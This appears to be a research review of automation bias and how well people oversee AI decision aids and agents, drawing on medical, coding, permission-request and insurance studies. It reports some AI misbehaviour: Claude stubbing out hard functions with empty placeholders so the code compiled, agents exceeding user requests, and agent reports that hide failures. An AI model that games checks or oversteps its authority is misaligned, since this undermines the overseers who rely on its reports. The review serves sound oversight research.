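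### What this means for saving effort

If people followed wrong advice only to save effort, those who followed it would have skipped the check. The 11 students are evidence against this explanation, because they made the effort to check and still followed the wrong advice. In terms of the checking rule, their chance of finding the error was low for a reason unrelated to how many readings they opened.

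One defense of the account is that attention is also effort. Clicking on a reading takes little effort, but comparing it with what the student expects to see takes thought, and a student who has confirmed 18 diagnoses in a row has good reason to stop comparing. This is plausible, but it makes the account much harder to test. If "effort" covers any mental process that might have gone differently, every missed error counts as saved effort. Testing the account requires an independent measure of attention, such as the student's answers when the simulation stopped.

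The difference also matters in practice. If people skip checks, an employer can count the files they open and require more, but that count would miss people who open the files and take nothing in, such as the medical students who opened the drug reference and still acted on a false alert.

Habit probably matters as much as effort here. A check that has confirmed the same thing 18 times becomes a routine, and people can do it correctly without using the result. Manzey and colleagues' second experiment supports this indirectly. A failure of the aid affected people's behaviour more than a period in which it worked well, so one surprise seems to restore some of the attention people lose over many confirmations.

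### Doctors and their software

Outside aviation, medicine has the largest body of research on automation bias. Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed it in 2012, keeping 74 of 13,821 papers. When they pooled the studies that allowed a comparison, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. If doctors working alone got 20% of such cases wrong, they would get about 25% wrong with wrong advice. This effect is far smaller than among Skitka's students, perhaps because doctors know more about their task and look at the patient's details anyway.

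In 2014 the same team applied the stricter definition of over-reliance, which counts only right answers that people abandon. They asked 26 British general practitioners to prescribe for 20 imaginary patients, first alone and then with advice that was sometimes wrong. The doctors switched from a right prescription to a wrong one in 5.2% of cases and from wrong to right in 13.1%, so the advice corrected more errors than it caused.

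Software can also mislead doctors when it fails to flag a problem. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen et al., 2019) mentions reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues (2004) studied early software that marked possible cancers on mammograms. They gave readers a set of mammograms that included many cancers the software had failed to mark. Readers who used the software recognised 21% of these cancers, while a separate group without it recognised 46%.

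Such cancers are rare in ordinary screening, so the experiment exaggerates the harm in a clinic. Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied records of ordinary screening for more than 320,000 American women. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Radiologists who had worked both with and without the software found a significantly smaller share of cancers when using it. The study was not randomised, though, and clinics that bought the software may have differed in other ways.

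An average of this kind can hide opposite effects. Andrey Povyakalo and colleagues (2013) reanalysed a British trial in which 50 readers judged 180 mammograms with and without the software. It slightly helped the 44 weaker readers with the easier cancers, but the six best readers recognised 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 hardest cancers when they used it. Strong readers have more accuracy to lose when they rely on a tool that is worse than they are at difficult cases.

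Experience only partly protects people from following wrong advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
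|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very much | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls are large, but they come from comparing different mammograms. The radiologists did not rate the 12 misleading cases unaided, so some errors may have come from the images themselves. Competent readers also disagree about when to use some neighbouring categories on the scale. The gap between the most experienced radiologists and the rest is more informative because they all saw the same cases, although the most experienced group had only five people.

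Trials with language models have found a similar vulnerability. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases and let them consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. For half of them, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnosis, compared with 84.9% for the others.

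If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the whole difference came from the altered ones, where it would be about 23 percentage points. Part of that difference is due to the loss of good advice, since the comparison group had correct recommendations instead of none. The trial therefore measures the effect of bad advice relative to good advice rather than to no advice.

The influence of bad advice is easier to isolate in simpler tasks. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images by their proportion of dark and light cells, a task so easy that they made almost no mistakes on most images. Participants advised by a biased AI made errors on the one type of image that the AI got wrong, and they repeated these errors when they later worked without it.

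People who follow wrong advice from an AI may well have noticed that it makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) found that 82% of participants who had received no warning, and 93% of those who had, reported afterwards that they had detected errors in the AI's results. Evidently, people can know that a system makes mistakes and still miss a particular one.

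### Advice that people discount

People can also give automation too little weight, so good advice often does not bring its full benefit. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, although extra information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight.

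They also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent, although both came largely from the same image. If a harmless shadow looks like a tumour to the AI, it may look like one to the radiologist as well, so agreement between them is less reassuring than agreement between two separate tests. A radiologist can be too sceptical when the AI disagrees with her and too confident when it agrees.

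People can also fail to benefit from a language model that outperforms them. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors difficult written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. The doctors scored 76% with it and 74% without, while the model alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors who did not have it. In a 2025 trial by many of the same researchers, 92 doctors made decisions about treatment and care. Those with the model scored 6.5 points higher than those without and spent about two minutes longer on each case. Both trials used a model that is now old, and their written cases included all the information the model needed, unlike a consultation with a real patient.

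In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, people searched for targets under time pressure with a highly reliable aid. Person and aid together mostly did worse than the aid would have alone, so people were overriding it when they should not have. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) found a similar pattern in American bail decisions, where about nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they departed from its recommendation.

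But people can also override wrong advice. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had made some of the computer's risk scores wrong. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had evidence independent of the score, including the caller's account and the family's records.

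### Teachers who correct only half the error

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether people treat wrong advice differently because it comes from a machine, which most experiments on wrong advice cannot show. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a pupil's exercise with five answers, a list showing which were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposal was too harsh. For others, only one was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposal was too lenient. The researchers randomly labelled the proposal as the work of a colleague or of an AI system.

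When the mark was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from an AI ended up an average of 1.58 points away from the fair mark, compared with 1.38 points for those who believed it came from a colleague. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the gap at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference.

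So the teachers deferred to harsh marks when they were labelled as AI, and did not over-correct lenient ones. But the result for lenient marks is imprecise. The plausible range runs from a correction 0.64 points better under the AI label to one 0.41 points worse, so the effect could be as large as the one for harsh marks, in either direction.

The label also mattered less than the proposed mark. That mark was three points off, and every teacher could work out the fair one by counting to five. Yet when the proposal carried a colleague's name, teachers left an average of nearly half the error in place if the mark was too harsh, and almost two-thirds if it was too lenient. Much of what looks like automation bias may be a general reluctance to move far from a number that someone has already written down.

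Goulas and colleagues attribute the deference mainly to how competent teachers thought the grader was. This is the weakest part of their argument, because teachers rated the graders after choosing their marks. They rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both situations, but a teacher who had just let a harsh mark stand had a reason to describe its source as competent.

### What decides the direction of error?

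Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from the cases that researchers choose. Suppose a clerk always pays the midpoint between her own estimate of a repair and the program's, and she handles two claims that each have a true cost of €1,000. In the first, she estimates €800 and the program proposes €1,000, so she pays €900 and has given the program too little weight. In the second, she estimates €1,000 and the program proposes €1,400, so the same habit leads her to pay €1,200 and give the program too much weight.

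An experimenter who plants wrong advice will see only the mistake of following it, while one who measures average performance with a good system will mostly see people rejecting correct advice. Neither result alone shows that people trust machines too much or too little.

People's habits do differ, though, in some fairly consistent ways, depending partly on whether they have evidence of their own. The hotline staff and the most experienced radiologists had some basis for disagreement, while a beginner who doubts the machine has nothing on which to base a different answer. Experts can also give automated advice too little weight. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found that ordinary people gave numerical advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm, whereas national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, and were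 less accurate as a result.

Whether people follow wrong advice also depends on whether they have seen the system fail. In experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015), people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. Skitka's results suggest that this effect is weaker when people must decide quickly. Her students thought the aid was worse than it was, yet still followed two-thirds of its wrong recommendations. They had a few seconds to respond, with one hand on a joystick and a message on the screen showing which button to press, whereas Dietvorst's participants had time to decide whether to use the algorithm at all.

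## How well do people check generative AI and AI agents?

Most experiments on automation bias used an aid that did one job, and the students in Skitka's experiment could check the aid against gauges on the same screen. Generative AI, such as a chatbot built on a large language model, writes text or code on almost any subject. An AI agent uses such a model to carry out a whole task in many steps, like searching files, editing them and running commands. The person who has to check the work may see only the finished result.

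### Why the output is harder to check

Suppose the insurer replaces its claims program, which only proposed a decision, with an agent that reads the file, asks the garage for a missing invoice, works out a payment and writes the customer a two-page letter. The clerk still has to approve the result, but most of the quantities in the checking rule have changed.

She can no longer learn a single error rate for the agent, because it may be excellent at car claims and poor at claims that involve two policies, and an update may change both. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call this "capability unpredictability" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

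Checking also takes more work. A generated letter contains dozens of statements, and often there is no single correct version to compare it with. An agent's plans, commands and intermediate results could show where a mistake came from, but the agent produces them faster than anyone can read them.

Errors are also harder to recognise, because a letter with mistakes reads as smoothly as a correct one. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations alone, as a sign of accuracy. An agent's report on its own work can also hide failures.

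Finally, the overseer is often the user. Unlike a control room operator, who is paid to watch, the user of an agent wants a task finished, and time spent checking delays her own work.

### Programmers and errors that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who knew at least basic Python programming. Each did six short tasks in which an agent wrote one piece of code. Participants could read, run and edit the code or question the agent about it, and could hand it in once it passed a set of automatic tests. They were told that these tests covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

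In each round of three tasks, the agent's code was correct for one task and visibly wrong for another, with a failed test and a comment that explained the problem. The code for the remaining task had a silent error, meaning it was wrong but passed the tests. Between the two rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done.

They resolved 10 of 36 silent errors in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the example supplied with the task did not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the balance should then have been zero.

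The table shows how all 71 attempts ended.

| What the participant did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic tests alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the error | 28 |

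Very few people skipped checking. In 28 of the 43 failures, they checked the wrong thing, which included asking the agent to check its own code. Five people had the evidence in front of them and still failed, like Manzey's students, who opened the right readings but followed the wrong diagnosis.

Knowing what to test seems to depend on skill. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of their silent errors, and the six beginners resolved 17%. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely used them. In the annotation experiment, the 2,784 participants also most often missed the errors they could recognise only by understanding the subject.

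Participants' confidence was almost no help in telling good work from bad. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Among the 16 people who resolved one silent error and missed the other, the average thoroughness rating was almost a point higher for the one they resolved. A manager could therefore learn more by asking programmers whether they checked less than usual than by asking how confident they are.

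Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent error and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. The extra five minutes include the time spent repairing the code and testing it again, not just finding the error. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty, with participants resolving 8% of the silent errors in one and 75% in another.

Participants recognised the error in 31% of attempts in the first round and 54% in the second. They went beyond the automatic tests in about 92% of attempts in both rounds, so the improvement did not come from checking more often. By the second round, they had seen that code could pass the tests and still be wrong, and one participant said he had begun to suspect a trap. They had also had more practice. Because every participant received the feedback, the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of practice. A programmer who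 never hears about her silent errors may stay closer to 31%.

A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. The direction of this difference fits Manzey's finding that a failure of the aid affects people more than a period in which it works well.

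The size of the effect is much less certain. The 11 attempts came from only six people, although the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty. The lower figure is also odd. Participants who met the silent error before the visible failure resolved it about 39% of the time. If the visible failure had simply stopped making people alert, their success rate should have returned to roughly that level instead of falling far below it.

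### Choosing to check less

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, several of whom described deliberate trade-offs. One accepted lower quality when he was rushing. Another would not use the AI's output directly for an important task but readily accepted it for a minor one. A third checked the output at first but stopped once the system seemed to be doing a good job. A fourth knew he was not evaluating the output properly and called this "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness.

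All of this fits Hollnagel's principle and the checking rule. It also suggests that the experiment may overstate how many errors people miss in important work, since a mistake in a practice task harms nobody. One participant said the tasks felt low stakes and she would check more if the stakes were higher.

However, people who knowingly take a risk should expect that the result may be wrong. A programmer who hands in code after only a quick look, because it hardly matters, has no reason to be confident that it meets every requirement. Most of those who missed the silent errors were confident, so many of them probably thought they had checked enough. Some of the interviewees had made the same mistake. One did not notice that he had stopped verifying things until an AI cited an article that did not exist.

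### Advice and the loss of a second opinion

A person can correct an AI only when they disagree with it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a statement is true, whether a model is lying or whether an agent's plan is dangerous. At least three people answered each question under each condition, and the researchers used the most common answer.

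In one condition, people answered alone. In a second, people saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's model Sonnet, each with a short reason. In a third, Google's model Gemini divided the question into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

The table shows how often people were right. The first column of figures follows from the others and from the models' own accuracy.

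| Condition | AI right | AI wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with Sonnet | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| Alone, compared with Gemini | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| With Gemini's partial answers | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

People working alone never saw the AI's answer, so 36.7% is the share of Sonnet's errors that they could have corrected, not strictly a catch rate. With the AI's help, that share fell to about a fifth. Like the used-car buyers, people with help agreed with the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, so overall accuracy rose with Gemini even though people corrected fewer errors.

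Someone who always knew whether to trust the people or Sonnet would have been right on 78.0% of questions, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Nobody knows this in advance, and the automatic methods Shi and colleagues tried for choosing between them did slightly worse on average than the better of the two alone. When people had Sonnet's candidate answers, the possible gain shrank from about 13 points to 7, because their errors overlapped more with Sonnet's.

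Offering several answers did not solve the problem. On questions about lying models, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its three candidates was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. They saw the candidates in random order and did not know which one Sonnet preferred, so they were not simply deferring to its first choice. Perhaps whatever led the model to prefer the wrong answer also made it attractive to people.

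These comparisons are observational, as Shi and colleagues note, so they are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. Differences between the groups may explain part of the result. The researchers also took the AI's answers for the comparison from separate runs, some with web search, and these answers did not always match the advice people saw.

### Experts who kept their own scores

Noticing an error and acting on it are separate steps, and *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured both. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first scored each video on their own, then saw an AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers told them to verify the AI's scores rather than copy them. The researchers had planted errors by changing some of the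 AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and they analysed 26 of these errors.

The experts disagreed with the AI in 44% of cases when its score was a planted error and in 10% when it was correct. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors. They revised their own scores about as rarely when the AI was wrong (21% of cases) as when it was correct (17%).

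Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings. This can be correct, since an expert who has already given a video a sensible score should keep it when she sees that the AI's score is wrong. But when an insurance clerk doubts an agent's letter and changes nothing, the agent's version is sent.

The experts' reluctance to revise their scores did more harm when the AI was right. In a video on cell division, the narrator placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage. The AI flagged the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation. Across the scores that Dong and colleagues had not altered, seeing the AI's assessment reduced the experts' average error only from 0.87 to 0.73 points. Even this reduction may overstate how much the AI helped, because the researcher who set the correct scores had read its comments.

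### Approving what an agent does

An agent that runs commands can do harm before anyone sees a finished result, so many agents ask for permission first. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask the user to allow or refuse a command before running it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 93% from an earlier publication.

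A high approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect overseer approves 99.9% of them. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans it proposes, although they may reject many of them out of preference rather than because they found an error.

A better test is to plant a dangerous request. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a programming study. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

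Anthropic used this result to justify replacing most permission requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers might also have been more careful with their own files than they were in a test environment, where a destructive command could not damage anything of theirs. Even so, 13.6% is a very low catch rate for commands that were meant to be obvious.

At that rate, reading requests takes a lot of time for each harm it prevents. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each request takes five seconds to read. A user who catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones spends about ten hours reading for each one she stops. If she catches only 5%, she spends about 28 hours. This may still be worthwhile if the command would have deleted a company's database, but not if it would have deleted a file she could restore in a minute.

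Mitchell and colleagues use "approval fatigue" to describe how people stop paying close attention to what they approve when an agent keeps asking. The fall from 17% to 5% could reflect this fatigue, but it could also reflect ordinary learning. Each harmless request is evidence that the next will be harmless too, so a user can reasonably read less closely over time. The difference matters because a break would help someone who is tired but not someone who has learned to expect nothing dangerous.

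People also approve doubtful actions when they have had few requests to review. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. One group of 34 had to allow or refuse each of the agent's 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The group approved those seven actions 40.3% of the time. Fatigue probably explains little of this, because participants made only 18 decisions in a session of about 11 minutes.

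Some people probably approved these actions because they wanted them. Almost nine in ten let the agent telephone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Only one in five let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. About a third let it read private messages, which it seems less likely they wanted.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. One interviewee complained that using an agent to save time made little sense if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said that with three hours left before a deadline, they would read nothing and just test whether the result worked.

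About three-quarters of those surveyed said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. This is a sensible way to save time, but it works only if dangerous requests look dangerous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the file contains, so a user who reads only the request, however carefully, has not checked the action.

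The same work analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the agent's request for permission did not give the user enough information to judge the action's effect. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session.

Anthropic's usage data suggest that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Blockchain News reports that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes this to mean that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing.

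That is plausible, since a user who watches the whole task and steps in when it goes wrong may achieve more than one who keeps clicking "allow". But interruptions per turn are a poor measure of attention. If an experienced user's turns contain twice as many actions, interrupting 9% of them means fewer interruptions per action than interrupting 5% did before. The figures also don't show how many interruptions caught an error, or how many errors users failed to stop.

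### Half a million lines of code

Some tasks are too large for a person to read every line. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's model Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language, into another language, Rust. The work took 11 days, and he supervised it himself, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. He estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year.

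At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and the finished change added more than a million lines. Reading a million lines at one line a second would take an engineer about 278 hours, or seven working weeks. Sumner checked the work in other ways.

He did much of the careful work at the start. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns in the code, read the resulting guides himself, and tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. Hollnagel calls this being thorough now to be efficient later.

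Other copies of Claude then reviewed each change. Each reviewer saw only the new code, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and was told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer found code that compiled cleanly and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice, an error that can crash a program.

The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which makes about a million comparisons between what the program does and what it should do. The tests were written in a different language from either version of the program, so they worked on both. In the first full run on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later the number was down to 23.

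Sumner still read some of the output, mainly to find faults in the process. At one point, Claude was making the code compile by replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders. He changed the instructions so that the reviewing copies would reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

Anthropic began shipping the new version inside Claude Code on 17 June. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reports that it started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". He puts the AI's cost at about $165,000. Sumner's account is not neutral, because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. The quiet reception is good evidence that the new version had few obvious faults, but weaker evidence that it had few silent errors.

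A translation also suits this method unusually well, because the old program defines the right answer to almost every test. Dissanayake's participants had automatic tests too, and several trusted them too much, even though they covered only the basics. For a new program, someone has to decide what could go wrong and write a test for it. Most of the participants who missed a silent error had failed at that step.

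## How do employers and laws affect how much gets checked?

Sumner could decide how to check Claude's work and how long to spend on it, but most overseers have less choice. Their employer sets the number of cases, the number of people who handle them and the targets those people must meet, and often decides who is held responsible for mistakes. These decisions can largely determine how an overseer trades speed against care before she starts work.

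### What a quota leaves time for

A quota of 400 cases in an eight-hour day leaves 72 seconds for each, without any breaks. Suppose an insurance clerk needs 15 seconds to approve a proposal unread and five minutes if she opens the file and checks it. If she checks a share *s* of her cases, her average time per case is

15 + 285 × *s* seconds.

To stay within 72 seconds, she can check at most 20% of the files, or 80 a day. The table shows the effect of other quotas, assuming she picks files at random and a check finds 70% of errors.

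| Cases per day | Seconds per case | Share she can check | Share of errors she can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 288 | 96% | 67% |
| 200 | 144 | 45% | 32% |
| 400 | 72 | 20% | 14% |
| 800 | 36 | 7% | 5% |

When the quota rises from 100 to 400 claims a day, the number of files she opens falls only from 96 to 80, but her catch rate falls much more because those 80 checks have to cover four times as many claims. She could catch more by picking the riskier claims, but trying harder would not give her more hours. Checking all 400 would take more than 33 hours a day, so a manager who demands it without lowering the quota commits what Hollnagel calls the ETTO fallacy.

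The manager could instead hire three more clerks, so that each of the four clerks gets 100 claims. At €24 an hour, that costs another €576 a day. If the program gets 5% of claims wrong and each missed error costs €200, the extra checks prevent losses of about €2,120 a day. At an error rate of 1%, they prevent only about €420. If the insurer bears a fifth of the loss and customers bear the rest, it would save money in either case by not hiring the clerks.

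### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Many American states require health insurers to have a company doctor review a claim before refusing it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

The doctors used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna listed the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses. A computer picked out claims that did not match the list, and doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 refusals.

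The reason was the cost of checking. An ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, because a nurse screened the claim and a doctor then reviewed it, so paying small bills was cheaper. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PxDx, said that reviewing every refusal by hand would mean hiring many more doctors and was "not efficient". In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated this would produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per refusal, less than an ordinary review would have cost.

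Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Patients' appeals could have revealed mistakes, but the company expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician, and he lost his first appeal. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided it had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

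The speed of the refusals does not show how many were wrong. Comparing a diagnosis with a list is simple, and a company can put careful medical judgement into the list beforehand. But the comparison misses any good reason for an unusual test that is in the patient's file. ProPublica later reported that about 80% of appealed refusals in some of Cigna's Medicare plans were overturned. Those refusals were of requests for approval before treatment, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure is weak evidence of PxDx's error rate.

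Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody loses care, because the reviews take place after treatment. It also denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In court it called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

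Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, and in March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of their case to continue. Cigna had argued that it met the terms of its health plans because doctors used the system. Drozd rejected this argument. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) quotes him as saying that the plans do not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He dismissed the patients' claims for benefits and three plaintiffs whose bills, according to Cigna, had never gone through PxDx.

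That ruling established only that the remaining claims were plausible. The two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that they were still gathering evidence in August 2026. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, a similar suit was under way in Connecticut, and the court had scheduled the California trial for November 2027. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*, some other insurers deny that an algorithm handled the claim at all, and patients who sue them may find it hard to prove otherwise.

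### Supervising AI in banks and at Anthropic

Banks are now giving AI agents similar office work. For its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), Wolters Kluwer asked 230 practitioners at American banks which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety arrangements. According to American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, 34% chose automation bias, 27% misaligned incentives, 21% a skills gap and 17% staff using AI without approval.

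The first two answers are hard to separate. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, told American Banker that people rewarded for getting through a process quickly will probably defer to the AI. A bank could then record deference caused by its own targets as automation bias. The survey also measures what bankers worry about, not how often their staff miss errors, and it comes from a company that sells compliance services to banks.

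Patrick Hall of George Washington University told American Banker about the opposite problem. If an agent prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person then spends 11 hours verifying them, the bank may have saved nothing. His figures are hypothetical, but he expects companies to advertise the three minutes and leave out the 11 hours. Banks have promised investors billions of dollars in benefits from AI, according to American Banker's *Pressure, FOMO*. Those promises give managers a reason to prefer the three-minute figure.

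Anthropic's paper *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company's AI agents worked six hours in interactive sessions for every hour that its employees worked. An employee who did nothing but supervise would therefore have ten minutes for each hour of an agent's work.

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long people would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports estimates of 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who read for 40 hours a week would get through less than a tenth of the output. People don't need to read all of it, since much of it may be intermediate work, but someone has to decide which parts to read.

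Managing agents has become a large part of the job. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the share of employees' interactive Claude sessions spent on "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. These are shares of sessions, not of working time, and meta-work includes building tools and writing instructions for agents as well as checking their output. Agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person. An employer could respond by hiring more people or by letting agents proceed without asking. One employee described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible, which makes the second response more likely.

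### Skill as a cost that comes later

An employer that saves time by automating a task may also lose some of the skill needed to check it. Bainbridge predicted this in 1983, and a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues measured something close to it in colonoscopy. They studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to point out possible polyps during the examination. After the AI was introduced, the doctors did some colonoscopies with it and some without.

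The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before AI was introduced and 648 in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The doctors were experienced. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This may not reflect a loss of skill. The patients before and after may have differed in unmeasured ways. The doctors may also have been busier, because the number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Obaro's radiologists found less as the day went on, so a heavier workload could also have led these doctors to find less.

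Another reason for doubt is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than the 28.4% they had found before they had it. Such software raises detection in most trials, so something else may have lowered it after the AI was introduced, in examinations both with and without AI, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the computer to mark polyps, a habit they could probably drop faster than they could relearn a skill.

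The study is therefore good evidence that unaided detection fell at these centres, but weaker evidence of the cause. Research on pilots makes it more plausible that the cause was a loss of skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew an approach by hand than total flying experience was.

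Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to show why a sensible employer might let workers' skills decline. In the model, people and an automated checker look for errors together, and the employer decides how much practice to pay for. The better the checker, the fewer extra errors a skilled person catches while the checker is working, so the employer pays for less practice. The table shows the two extremes of their numerical example.

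| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails |
|---|---|---|
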